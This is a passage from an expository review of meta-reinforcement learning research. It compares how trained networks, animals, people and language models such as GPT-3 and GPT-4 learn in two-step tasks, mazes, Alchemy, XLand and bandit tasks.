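| Trial | What happened | Probability that pink is richer | Planner's estimates (pink, blue) | Next choice: latent-state | Next choice: planner | Next choice: reward-as-cue |
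|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pink, reward | 0.79 | 0.75, 0.50 | A | A | A |
| 2 | Pink, reward | 0.92 | 0.88, 0.50 | A | A | A |
| 3 | Blue, reward | 0.73 | 0.88, 0.75 | A | A | B |
| 4 | Pink, no reward | 0.41 | 0.44, 0.75 | B | B | B |

The reward-as-cue rule reacts to the first contrary outcome, while the latent-state learner and the planner respond only after a second one. The latter two make the same choices throughout, and with the best settings they also earned about the same reward in the simulations.

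The planner and the latent-state learner can still disagree after some histories. Suppose the first four trials all lead to pink and give a reward, and the fifth leads to pink without one. The planner's estimate for pink falls from 0.97 to 0.48, just below the 0.50 it still has for blue, so it chooses A about 49% of the time. The latent-state learner still assigns a probability of 0.87 to pink being richer. In the simulations it acted against its belief on 19% of trials, so here it would choose A 81% of the time.

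### Which analyses tell the strategies apart

Akam and colleagues applied each of the common analyses to every learner. The table shows which analyses can distinguish each learner from a planner on the simplified task.

| Analysis | Model-free learner | Reward-as-cue | Latent-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay probabilities | No | No | No |
| Stay probabilities with the correct-choice predictor | Yes | No | No |
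| Regression on several past trials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing how well each model predicts the choices | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a lot of data |

The regression on several past trials estimates how much the events of each one still affect the current choice. For a planner, this influence fades gradually as trials pass, and for the latent-state learner it fades in much the same way. For the reward-as-cue learner, only the last trial matters.

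Model comparison fits each strategy to an agent's choices and identifies the one that makes those choices most probable. It picked out the right strategy every time in the simulations, but the differences in fit were small, and each learner had played 100,000 trials. Experiments with real animals produce far less data. Animals' behaviour may also mix several strategies, and no model is likely to match any of those strategies exactly.

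How likely an agent is to develop such a strategy depends on its experience. It can learn the regularity behind both strategies only after the richer state has switched many times. People in the original experiment had about 200 trials and were told beforehand how the task worked, so Akam and colleagues think it unlikely that most of them relied on fixed rules. But they suspect that long practice can lead people to do so. In one study, extra training made people's apparent planning resistant to distraction by a second task, as it would if they had replaced the planning with inference and a fixed rule.

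Trained networks have had much more practice than any person or animal. Each network in the 2018 study played a million trials, during which the richer state changed about 25,000 times.

### What the trained networks learned

The evidence from Wang and colleagues (2018) rules out only the reward-as-cue strategy. Outcomes from several trials back still influenced their networks' choices, which a reward-as-cue rule cannot explain. But a latent-state learner would show the same influence, and it could also produce the model-based prediction errors they found.

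In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and compared them with all four kinds of learner. Each network's activity fell into groups by the last second-stage state and whether it had given a reward. Within each group the activity formed a curve, and its position along the curve roughly corresponded to the probability of choosing one option over the other.

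Overall, model-based and latent-state models fitted the networks' choices best. But when the researchers compared choice probabilities trial by trial, only the latent-state model was consistent with the networks. The more training a network received, the more closely its activity followed latent-state inference.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) reached the same conclusion by a different method. They measured a network's preference as the log odds of choosing one option over the other, and plotted how much each kind of outcome changed that preference. For a latent-state learner, a failure in pink has the same effect as a reward in blue, because both are equally strong evidence for the same condition. A model-based learner with separate estimates for the two states updates only the estimate for the state it visited.

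The trained network's plot resembled that of the latent-state learner and differed from those of the model-based learners. Early in training, the plot resembled no known model. Even after training, the match was imperfect, because the same preference could change by slightly different amounts depending on the history. The bandit networks of Mikulik and colleagues similarly kept details, such as the order of outcomes, that an ideal player would not need.

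This result fits Ortega and colleagues' argument that training favours the best strategy for a family of problems. In this family, the transition odds never change and an outcome in either state is equally informative, so the best strategy is to track which state gives more reward and choose the option that usually leads there. Recalculating the value of each option on every trial would not increase reward.

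Akam and colleagues note that latent-state inference is itself a kind of model of the world, and that model-free and model-based control are better seen as ends of a spectrum. But passing the task with frozen weights does not show that a network can predict, at the time of choice, where an action will lead.

### Tiny networks as a way to find strategies

Model comparison can only find strategies that someone has already thought of, so Ji-An and colleagues also use networks to look for unknown ones. They train each network to predict the choices of a single animal or person, rather than to earn rewards, and give it as few units as possible, often between one and four. The network receives the last action, state and reward, and outputs the probability of each possible next choice.

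With so few units, researchers can plot the network's entire memory. Ji-An and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners with known strategies, and the tiny networks predicted their choices as well as the true models did. They then compared the networks with more than 30 established models on animal data, and the networks predicted choices better than any of those models that tracked the same number of changing quantities. For four rats on a two-step task, with about 34,000 trials in total, two units were enough.

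In the rats, a reward after a rare transition pushed the network's preference towards indifference, whereas a planner would come to prefer the option it had not chosen. None of the established models had this shift towards indifference. Several mice showed it too, and it was stronger in animals that did the task better. The trained reward-seeking networks did not show it. Wang and colleagues had found similar stay probabilities in rats and networks, so similar averages can come from different rules for updating a preference.

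The method needs a lot of data because a one-unit or two-unit network has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the established models. The network needs 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform them. People usually complete only 150 to 200 trials, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then, for each person, trained a small network to imitate the large one. These tiny networks again predicted choices better than the established models for the 1,961 people who had played the original two-step task. A network also describes only the choices it was trained on, and a good prediction does not prove that the animal's brain follows the same rule.

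Researchers can also use networks to check whether an existing model is worth improving. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, reason that a flexible network will predict a person's choices much better than the model if the model is wrong, but hardly better if the person chooses erratically. In simulations, this test was correct in 86% of cases about whether an agent followed the assumed strategy. They then applied it to 54 people. The usual mixture of model-free and model-based learning predicted choices less accurately for people with lower IQ scores, mainly because their choices were noisier and apparently not because they used a different strategy.

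### What people do in the task

Even that mixture may not describe people correctly. Feher da Silva and Hare (*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, 2020) argue that people mostly plan, and that much of their apparent model-free learning comes from misunderstanding the task.

The two researchers came to this view by accident, according to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their account for general readers. In their own experiment, rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the rules, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave every event a physical cause. The signs of model-free learning then disappeared. In simulations, agents that only planned but misunderstood the task looked like a mixture of both kinds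 of learner.

Suppose a person plans but wrongly thinks that the transition odds keep changing. She chooses A, lands in blue and gets a reward. She now believes both that blue is good and that A leads there, so she chooses A again, as a model-free learner would. In one of the simulations from 2015, the faster a planner revised its estimates of the transitions, the stronger the effect of reward became and the weaker the interaction.

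The evidence on instructions is mixed, however. When another group repeated the experiment with the story instructions and 59 participants, more than twice as many as before, the choices again pointed to a mixture of planning and model-free learning. Excluding people who failed questions about the rules made no real difference. The preprint *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2020) supports the view that what people know about the task matters most. Better instructions therefore seem to increase planning, but it is uncertain whether they remove model-free learning altogether.

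Planning a whole sequence of actions can also look like model-free learning. A person may decide at the start to go "left, then right" and do so whichever state comes up. If she earns a reward, she repeats the sequence, including its first choice, regardless of the transition. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, point out that this happens only if she remembers the outcome as "reward" or "no reward", without linking it to the path she took. They replaced these two outcomes with points from −5 to 5, which makes remembering outcomes this way impractical. In two experiments, people showed signs both of planning whole sequences and of model-free learning of single choices.

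A purely model-based pattern in a network is a poor reason to call the network more or less human. The pattern people show depends on their instructions, how long they practice and the form of the reward, while the networks received no instructions and had thousands of times more practice.

### Making planning worth the effort

One way to improve the task is to reward planning more. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning does not earn more reward on the original task, and this held for learners with many different settings across 1,000 sets of drifting reward odds. Two published variants had almost the same problem, although one was meant to have different reward odds and the other had transitions that never varied.

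The study traced the problem to five features of the task that make a planner's estimates less accurate or its choices less important. It then introduced a version in which planning does earn more, and people relied on planning more than they did in the original. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the demands of the environment guide which kind of control people use.

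A network trained by reward learns to plan only if planning earns it more reward. But the greater differences between good and bad options that make planning worthwhile also make it easier to learn a strategy that needs no planning, because the location of the last reward predicts the best next choice. Akam and colleagues suggested limiting training to prevent this, but that is hardly possible with a network that needs thousands of episodes to learn anything.

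### Reversing the transitions

Their other suggestion was to change where the options lead. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, built such a task for mice. A mouse first poked a top or bottom port, and then the left or right port lit up and might give water. Each first choice led to its usual side 80% of the time. From time to time, the usual sides swapped, each side's chance of reward changed, or both changes happened together.

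The reward-as-cue rule fails when the port that usually leads to each side switches from time to time. Suppose a mouse has just got water on the left. It should choose the port that now usually leads left, which could be the top or the bottom one. Over many reversals, each is equally likely, so the place of the last reward no longer predicts the best choice.

A rule that also takes the last choice into account does better, but the best rule that uses only one trial is win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose that the mouse chose the top port, went left and got water, and that one side gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%. With no earlier evidence, there is a 0.8 probability that top usually leads left and a 0.8 probability that left is the richer side. Top is the better choice if both are true or both are false, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The result would be the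 same if the mouse had gone right and got water there, so the transition doesn't help an agent that remembers only one trial. To do better than win-stay, lose-shift, an agent has to combine evidence about the transitions with evidence about the rewards over several trials.

Seventeen mice did about 230,000 trials after three weeks of training. At the end of blocks in which one choice was better, they made that choice 68% of the time. They adjusted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did.

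The interaction between reward and transition on the last trial, the usual signature of planning, had no detectable effect on the mice's choices. But the mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward and also after a common transition, as would be expected of a planner that has to learn the transitions. Such a planner chooses the option it expects to lead to the better side. A common transition strengthens that expectation, while a rare one suggests that the other option now leads there. A model-free learner shows little effect of the transition. However, the simulated planner did show some interaction between reward and transition, and on that measure the mice looked more like the model-free learner.

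The best-fitting model combined planning with model-free learning, gradual forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Mice given a version with fixed transitions behaved very differently, which suggests that the two versions call for different strategies. Ji-An and colleagues fitted tiny networks to the data from the reversing version and needed four units for the best predictions, compared with one or two for simpler tasks. This fits the idea that the animals had to keep track of more.

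A network could still solve the mouse task without looking ahead. The task has six kinds of block, one for each combination of two transition arrangements and three reward arrangements. With enough training, a network could learn to infer which kind of block it is in and store the best choice for each. Reversing the transitions rules out simple rules based on the last reward, but it only makes this latent-state strategy more complicated.

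### Announcing the reversals

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, used a version of the two-step task in which a cue signals when the transitions have reversed. Their agent has two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One chooses the actions. The other learns to predict those choices, but noise in its connections forces it to predict them in a simple way. The agent loses reward if the first network's choices differ greatly from the second's predictions, so it departs from its simple habits only when doing so gains more reward than it loses.

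With carefully chosen settings, the network that chose the actions showed the planning pattern, and the simple one showed the model-free pattern. Removing the first network made the agent's behaviour less model-based. Over a wider range of settings, however, either network could show either pattern. A preference for simplicity can therefore separate planning and habit into different networks, but it does not always do so.

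The cue is useful for testing because an agent that understands it should change its first choice right after the cue changes, before any new reward arrives. A learner that only credits rewards to its choices cannot do this. But a network trained on all the combinations can store the correct response to each, since there are only four (two cues and two possible richer states).

Experimenters could leave one of the four cases out of training. They could train a network to choose A when pink is richer and the transitions are normal, B when pink is richer and they are reversed, and B when blue is richer and they are normal. They would then freeze its weights and test it with blue richer and the transitions reversed. The correct choice is A, because A now leads to blue. A network that treated the cue for reversed transitions and blue being richer as two separate reasons to choose B would favor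 B even more strongly here. To choose A, a network would have to combine information about where the options lead with information about where the rewards are.

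## Mazes, memory tasks and automatically generated tasks

In the two-step task, the reward arrives one move after the first choice. In a maze, an agent may make dozens of moves before it learns whether it went the right way, and it has to remember what it saw earlier. Experiments on memory and navigation can also become meta-tasks, as long as each new problem changes something the agent has to find out.

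### The T-maze and its flag

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. A cue at the entrance indicates which arm holds the food, and the animal has to remember the cue until it reaches the junction.

Miconi's version begins in a state that shows one of two stimuli. In the corridor, action 1 moves the agent forward and action 0 keeps it in place. At the junction, action 0 turns the agent left and action 1 turns it right, and both lead back to the entrance for the next trial. The program draws two new stimuli for each problem, so the agent also has to find out which of them means left.

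The reward at the junction depends on the cue, but the junction is the same state whichever cue the agent saw. The program could contain two copies of the maze, one for each cue, but it is simpler to use a flag, a variable that starts each trial at 0 and is set to 1 by the cue for "right". One rule rewards going left if the flag is 0, and another rewards going right if it is 1. An agent that received the flag as an input would not need to remember the cue.

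The agent has to remember each trial's cue during that trial and the meaning of both cues for the whole episode. It has to guess on the first trial, but the outcome reveals both meanings, because one cue means left and the other right. An agent scores at chance if it forgets the cue in the corridor or never learns what the cues mean. Experimenters can tell these failures apart by shortening the corridor, which helps only an agent that forgets the cue. If the stimuli were the same in every problem, a network could store their meanings in its weights, and the task would test only memory for the cue.

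### Finding a spot in the dark

In the water maze, which Richard Morris introduced in 1981, a rat swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform, and on later swims it can head straight there. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a simplified version called the dark room. The agent moves through a 9 by 9 grid in which one square gives a reward. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and its only stimulus is its own coordinates. Each trial begins in the centre and lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the rewarded square. That square, a special state in Miconi's format, stays the same throughout a problem.

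An agent that searches efficiently can find the rewarded square within four trials. In 20 steps it can visit at most 20 new squares, and the 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, each touching the centre, so it can cover one block per trial. After that, walking to the reward takes 4.4 steps on average, which leaves time for about 16.5 rewards per trial. A network that needs 50 trials therefore searches poorly, even though it has learned within the episode.

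Laskin and colleagues did not train their agent by reward. Their method, algorithm distillation, has three stages.

1. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate network on each of many problems. The researchers save everything each network does, from its first clumsy trials to its last.
2. They train a transformer to predict the next action in these records from the observations, actions and rewards before it, over a stretch that covers several trials.
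3. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new problem, with the record of its own behaviour as input.

The choices in the records get better over time, so the transformer can predict them well only if it learns to continue the improvement. It improved on new problems with its weights frozen. In the dark rooms, it reached the same final level as a network that Laskin and colleagues trained by the 2016 method for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze with camera images, it came within 13% of that method's level. A transformer trained only on records from fully trained agents mostly failed to explore or learn. Learning began to appear when the input covered about one trial, and near-perfect learning required two to four.

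The dark room is still a standard test. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses a room of 10 by 10 squares, with 80 possible reward squares for training and the other 20 for testing. Holding squares back matters because a network that has never found a reward on them may learn not to search them. Each trial lasts 100 steps, which is enough to search nearly the whole room, so this version depends less on memory across trials.

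### Keys, doors and alcoves

Laskin and colleagues also hid a key and a door in the same room. Finding the key earns a reward of 1, and reaching the door afterwards earns another. With 81 possible places for each, there are 6,561 problems, and the transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training. It performed almost perfectly on mostly unseen problems. But each square had probably held the key in about 20 training problems, so the test shows that the transformer could handle new combinations of familiar places.

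In 2016, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues discussed a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues as another case of meta-learning. The agent sees a three-dimensional maze from the inside. The maze never changes, but the goal moves among four alcoves from episode to episode. A trained recurrent network took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such improvement.

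The layout is always the same, so the network can store the map in its weights and only has to learn which of four alcoves holds the goal. That is closer to Harlow's task with four objects than to learning a new maze.

### How a transformer finds its way

Fang and Rajan, in *From Memories to Maps*, varied more than the place of the reward. They used a grid of 5 by 5 squares and tree-shaped mazes modelled on one that mice learn quickly. Each place had its own stimulus, a list of ten random numbers that changed with every problem. A fixed program walked through each maze, and the transformer received the record of that walk and had to choose the best action from a given place. The researchers trained it on the correct actions and then tested it with frozen weights on mazes with new stimuli.

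In the grid, the transformer did almost as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. If the recorded walk had reached the reward by a detour, it took a shorter route in more than 60% of tests, often through squares missing from the record. Random choices would find a shorter route in 2% of tests. Two standard model-free learners trained on the same records did clearly worse.

The researchers then asked whether the transformer itself learned in a model-free way. If it did, its activity should contain a value for each place, with higher values closer to the reward. In the grid, they could read such values from the activity, but the values followed the straight-line distance to the reward more closely than the number of steps, which suggests a map rather than learned values. In the tree mazes, the values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, although reaching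 it can take 12 steps.

A planner that looks ahead at the moment of choice needs information about the places between its position and the goal. The transformer relied mainly on memories of places near its current position and near the goal. When Fang and Rajan blocked its access to memories of the places in between, it still chose correctly.

The transformer uses a different strategy for each kind of maze. In the grid, it works out the layout from the recorded moves, calculates the direction of the goal and moves that way. In the tree maze, it marks the remembered moves that lie on the path from the trunk to the reward. When it has to choose a move, it checks whether its current place is on that path. If so, it takes the correct turn, which is also in memory. Otherwise, it moves back towards the trunk.

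Moving back towards the trunk is a good default, since it is the best move in 120 of the test maze's 127 places. An agent that always did this would be right in 94% of places but would never reach the reward from the trunk. Experimenters should therefore score whether the agent reaches the reward, as Fang and Rajan did, and not only how many single moves are correct.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategies are neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense. The tree strategy uses knowledge of where each move leads, but processes it while storing the memories, before any choice. Under a broader definition of planning, this could count as planning in advance. They analyzed the best of five trained models and allow that other settings may produce more conventional planning.

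### Drawing meta-tasks at random

Most of the tasks so far come from a handful of designs that researchers reuse. Miconi argues that a robust comparison of learning methods needs many more, and generates them automatically. The generator randomly chooses the table of transitions, the rules for rewards and flags, the stimulus of each state, and which quantities vary from problem to problem. These choices define a new meta-task, from which the program then draws individual problems. This process would hardly ever produce a maze, because a maze's states have to connect like neighbouring squares. For mazes, Miconi proposes arranging the states on a grid by hand.

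One generated task has three states and looks like this:

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 | Reward for acting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | To state 1 | To any state at random | 1 if state 0 is the special state |
| 1 | Usually to state 2 | Usually to state 0 | Always 1 |
| 2 | To state 1 | To state 1 | 1 if state 2 is the special state |

In each problem, the special state is either 0 or 2. In state 0, the best choice is always action 0, and in state 2 the choice makes no difference. The choice matters only in state 1, where the agent should take the action that usually leads to the special state. Miconi points out that the task amounts to a two-armed bandit, and that one of its reward rules is redundant because an earlier rule covers it.

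The task is even easier than a bandit. Every episode begins in state 0, so the first reward shows whether state 0 is the special state, and the agent never has to explore. The gain from learning is also modest. The agent spends every other step in state 1, so if "usually" means 80% of the time, the right action earns an average of 0.90 rewards per step, the wrong one 0.60, and guessing 0.75.

Another generated task happened to be a crude key-and-door task. State 2 gives a reward, but only after the agent has visited a key state, which can be any state except the starting one. According to the transition table, an agent that always heads for state 2 gets there about every third step and soon passes through the key state by accident. If the key, once found, counts for the rest of the episode, this agent collects roughly 30 rewards in 100 steps. Knowing where the key is from the start would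 add at most about 1.5 rewards. Miconi's filter would keep this task, because the best policies for different problems differ slightly, but a high score on it is weak evidence of learning.

A generated task can thus look like a meta-task but barely be one, which makes the score of the best fixed policy especially useful. Generated tasks are also used for training. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a transformer trained on a vast number of artificial tasks with random transitions and rewards.

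### Alchemy and its ideal player

Bandits are easy to analyse but simple, while rich video games are hard to analyse. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed the game *Alchemy* to be both rich and easy to analyse. In each trial, the player has three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player earns these points by dropping the stone into a cauldron.

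The effects of the potions and the values of the stones, together called the chemistry, stay the same for ten trials and then change. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but some rules hold in all of them. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so if the red potion makes a stone larger, the green one makes it smaller. An agent that has learned these rules needs fewer experiments to work out each new chemistry.

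The researchers programmed an ideal observer, which keeps track of every chemistry that fits the evidence and searches all sequences of actions up to the end of the current trial. They compared it with two trained agents, named after their training methods, and with a simple player that dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points. The table also includes a player that knows the chemistry from the start.

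| Player | Average points per episode |
|---|---|
| Knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO agent | 156.2 |
| V-MPO agent, game reduced to symbols | 155.4 |
| Random potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |

After more than four million training episodes, the better agent's performance was only 8% of the way from that of random potion use to that of the ideal observer. The agent did no better when it received the stones and potions as a list of symbols, so vision and movement did not explain its poor performance. It also used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, while the ideal observer needed fewer in the last. The agent's own experiments had ruled out most chemistries, but it did not use that information.

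The agent had lacked the ability to discover the hidden chemistry. When Wang and colleagues added the current chemistry to its symbolic input, it came close to the ideal score. It also came close without this information when it was trained on an additional task, such as counting the stones and potions of each kind.

Researchers still use Alchemy. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) compares a transformer's predictions in the game with those from exact inference, which eliminates every chemistry the evidence contradicts. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) adds a useful measure, the average score on ten trials after the chemistry has changed unexpectedly.

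### Worlds with more tasks than anyone can solve

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, uses a three-dimensional world, XLand 2.0, that allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task has a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close to each other. The program can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent's memory carries over from trial to trial within an episode.

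The team trained a large transformer on a pool of 25 billion tasks, using a procedure that favoured tasks at the edge of its abilities. They then froze its weights, tested it on 1,000 new tasks and scored the last trial of each episode. With more trials to practise, the agent scored higher on over 80% of the tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, it improved about as fast as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls. Some people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

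Training on a wide range of tasks makes it less likely that an agent merely recognises a familiar problem. Networks of the same size did better on new tasks after training on 25 billion tasks than after training on 200 million. But nobody can calculate the best strategy for most of these tasks. The researchers therefore divided the agent's reward by that of a copy trained further on the test tasks, and the copy may itself play badly. By this measure, an agent playing Alchemy could score close to 1 while earning about half of the possible reward.

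The wide range of tasks also makes studies harder to compare. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that the landmark systems used different test environments and different, often loosely defined, performance measures.

XLand-MiniGrid, a later version of XLand on a flat grid, keeps its variety and allows experiments that are orders of magnitude faster, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026). The agent never receives the goal or the rules, sees only a small area in front of it, and gets a single reward at the end if it reaches the goal. But the program contains the rules, and *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to calculate the exact sequence of steps that solves each task. This gives the best score for a player who knows the rules, but the best score for one who has to discover them is lower and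 remains unknown.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) separates training from testing more sharply by training language models on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing them on others, including Mastermind and a maze. To do well, a model has to handle a different kind of task, not just a new problem of a familiar kind.

### A foraging task for rats

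Animal laboratories keep producing tasks that could serve as tests for agents. Sun, Comrie and colleagues, in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, let rats forage in a maze with three patches, each with two ports that sometimes gave sweetened milk. The more often a rat visited the ports of one patch in a row, the less likely they were to pay. Moving to another patch restored the odds. As a task for an agent, it could look like this:

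| Element | Foraging task |
|---|---|
| States | The current port, and the number of visits to each port of the current patch since the agent entered it |
| Stimulus | The current port only |
| Actions | Go to one of the other five ports |
| Transitions | To the chosen port, with certainty. A move to another patch sets the visit counts back to 0 |
| Reward | 1 with probability p × 0.8ⁿ, where p is the port's basic chance and n is the number of earlier visits to it since the agent entered the patch |
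| Variables | The basic chance of each port (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8), new for every problem, with one patch better on average than the others |
| End of the episode | After 300 trials |

Miconi's flags can only be on or off, so in that format the visit counts would need extra states.

Suppose the ports of the best patch have reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and another patch has a port with 0.5. An agent that stays in the best patch for ten trials earns an average of 0.44 rewards per trial. One that alternates between the 0.8 port and the 0.5 port in the other patch earns 0.65, so an agent should leave the best patch even after a win. In the rats' maze, a run to another patch was twice as long as a run within one, which made somewhat longer stays worthwhile. A version for agents should also make moves between patches longer than moves within one.

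The four rats each did about 9,500 trials. Sun and colleagues fitted a learning model to their choices to estimate the factor by which the rats expected each visit to multiply a port's chance of reward. The estimate was close to 1 on the first day, which means the rats expected almost no fall, and close to the true value of 0.8 within a week. The rats also left more often after a reward and began making single visits to a poorer patch before returning to the best one.

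An artificial agent could store the 0.8 rule in its weights, and would need it to interpret losses correctly. On the fifth visit in a row, a port with a basic reward chance of 0.8 gives a reward only 33% of the time, so a loss there is weak evidence of how good the port will be after a break. An agent that treats every loss alike will abandon the best patch, while one that has learned the rule will visit another patch and come back.

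## Classic learning tasks given to language models

Most of the artificial agents described so far practised on thousands or millions of problems from one family of tasks before they were tested. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can attempt the same tasks without this practice. An experimenter describes the bandit or maze in words, adds a record of the choices and rewards so far, and asks for the next choice.

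### How the test changes

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model plays a space explorer looking for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y. The prompt lists the results of earlier trips, such as 100 coins on Planet X on trial 1 and none there on trial 2, and ends with a request to choose the next planet. After each choice, the program adds the result to the list and submits the longer prompt.

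| Element | Network of 2016 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Reward on thousands of problems from one family | General training on text |
| Fast learning | Activity that changes from trial to trial | Use of the growing prompt |
| Actions | One output for each lever | A letter or word in the answer |
| Reward | A number among the inputs | A phrase such as "found nothing" |
| New problem | The program clears the activity | The experimenter starts a new prompt |

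A language model's weights do not change while it answers, so classic learning tasks test whether it can improve with its weights frozen. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) calls any such improvement "in-context policy improvement".

The other control, testing on problems left out of training, is much harder to apply to language models. Laskin and colleagues could test their transformer on bandits whose best levers were the opposite of those in training because they had made the training records themselves. But language models train on text that includes articles about bandits and the algorithms that solve them, so experimenters can draw new odds for every problem but can't keep bandits out of the training.

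A good score from a network trained on bandit tasks shows that practice on that family of tasks produced a learner, while a good score from a language model shows that a general learner can handle the task, perhaps by applying a strategy it knows from text.

The prompt can also include information that other agents had to find out. One bandit in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) has four options and 50 choices, and its prompt includes a warning that the quality of each option may change. The prompt for another bandit includes a statement that the odds of reward stay the same throughout. The 2016 network had to infer the volatility from its rewards, whereas a language model may only be following the instructions.

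### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. They began with 12 short written problems, many of them famous. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six.

GPT-3 might have read classic psychology problems in training, and small changes to them caused it to make mistakes. In one problem, a cab is in an accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although the city had no black cabs. In a logic puzzle about four cards, changing the order of the cards turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

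The next tests therefore used tasks that a program generates trial by trial. One was the horizon task, a series of two-armed bandits that measures exploration. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so the player sees each option twice, or one option three times and the other once. The player then makes either one or six free choices.

Suppose option J has given 52, 49 and 52 points, and option F has given 48 once. J is the better option with one choice left, but F may be worth trying with six left. Choosing the less familiar option to learn about it is called directed exploration, and people do it more when they have more choices left.

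GPT-3 earned more than the human participants on the bandit task but showed no sign of directed exploration. It probably did well without it because the dictated choices already provide evidence about each option, so a player who always picks the option with the higher average does fairly well.

On the two-step task, GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning, an early hint that a language model can use the structure of a task. However, fixed rules that do not involve looking ahead can produce the same pattern.

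### Giving up on the best lever

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a harder test. Their main bandit had five levers, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. They built 32 prompt designs from five choices between two versions:

- The levers were either buttons or advertisements to show to users.
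- The prompt either hinted at the need to explore or was neutral.
- The history was either a raw list or a summary with each lever's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model gave either one lever or a probability for each.
- It either reasoned in writing first or answered at once.

With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 pulls. In more than 60% of them, it chose the best lever only a few times and then never again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. The greedy algorithm fails in the same way. If the best lever gives no reward on its first pull, its average is 0, and the algorithm may never return to it. In other set-ups, models failed in the opposite way, choosing all levers about equally often to the end.

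The researchers counted suffix failures because total reward was too noisy. Every pull requires a separate query to the model, which limited them to 10 or 20 runs of 100 pulls for most set-ups. On this bandit, a player who always pulls the best lever averages 60 rewards in 100 pulls, and one who pulls levers at random averages 44. Chance alone shifts the total of a single run by about 5 and the average of ten runs by about 1.5, which is enough to hide the difference between a good explorer and a mediocre one.

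Only one set-up, which combined GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and written reasoning, explored well. In 40 runs of 200 pulls each, it rarely gave up on the best lever, and its rewards were comparable to those of Thompson sampling. The same set-up failed without the summary.

When GPT-4 was given the summary, the experimenters' program had already done the bookkeeping that a recurrent network has to learn to do in its activity, so GPT-4 only had to choose. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary may not be available in more complex tasks.

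### Several problems in one prompt

These experiments start each problem with a new prompt, so the model cannot get better from one problem to the next the way Harlow's monkeys did by remembering earlier problems. The closest analogue of a learning set is in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), where Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues placed several tasks one after another in the same prompt. They report that the model's learning within a task improved as it worked through successive tasks.

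In these tasks, a language model does both kinds of learning from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. It can learn what the family of problems is like from the record of finished problems, and it identifies the right option from the record of the current one.

A Harlow test can show that a language model learns to learn only if the model doesn't already know the rule the problems share. A model that already follows win-stay, lose-shift would be right on the second trial of its first problem, so its score could not rise. Experimenters could use win-shift problems instead and plot second-trial scores against the number of earlier problems in the prompt. They could also test equally long prompts whose problems share no rule, to measure how much of the improvement comes from practice with the format.

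### Locking on to one option

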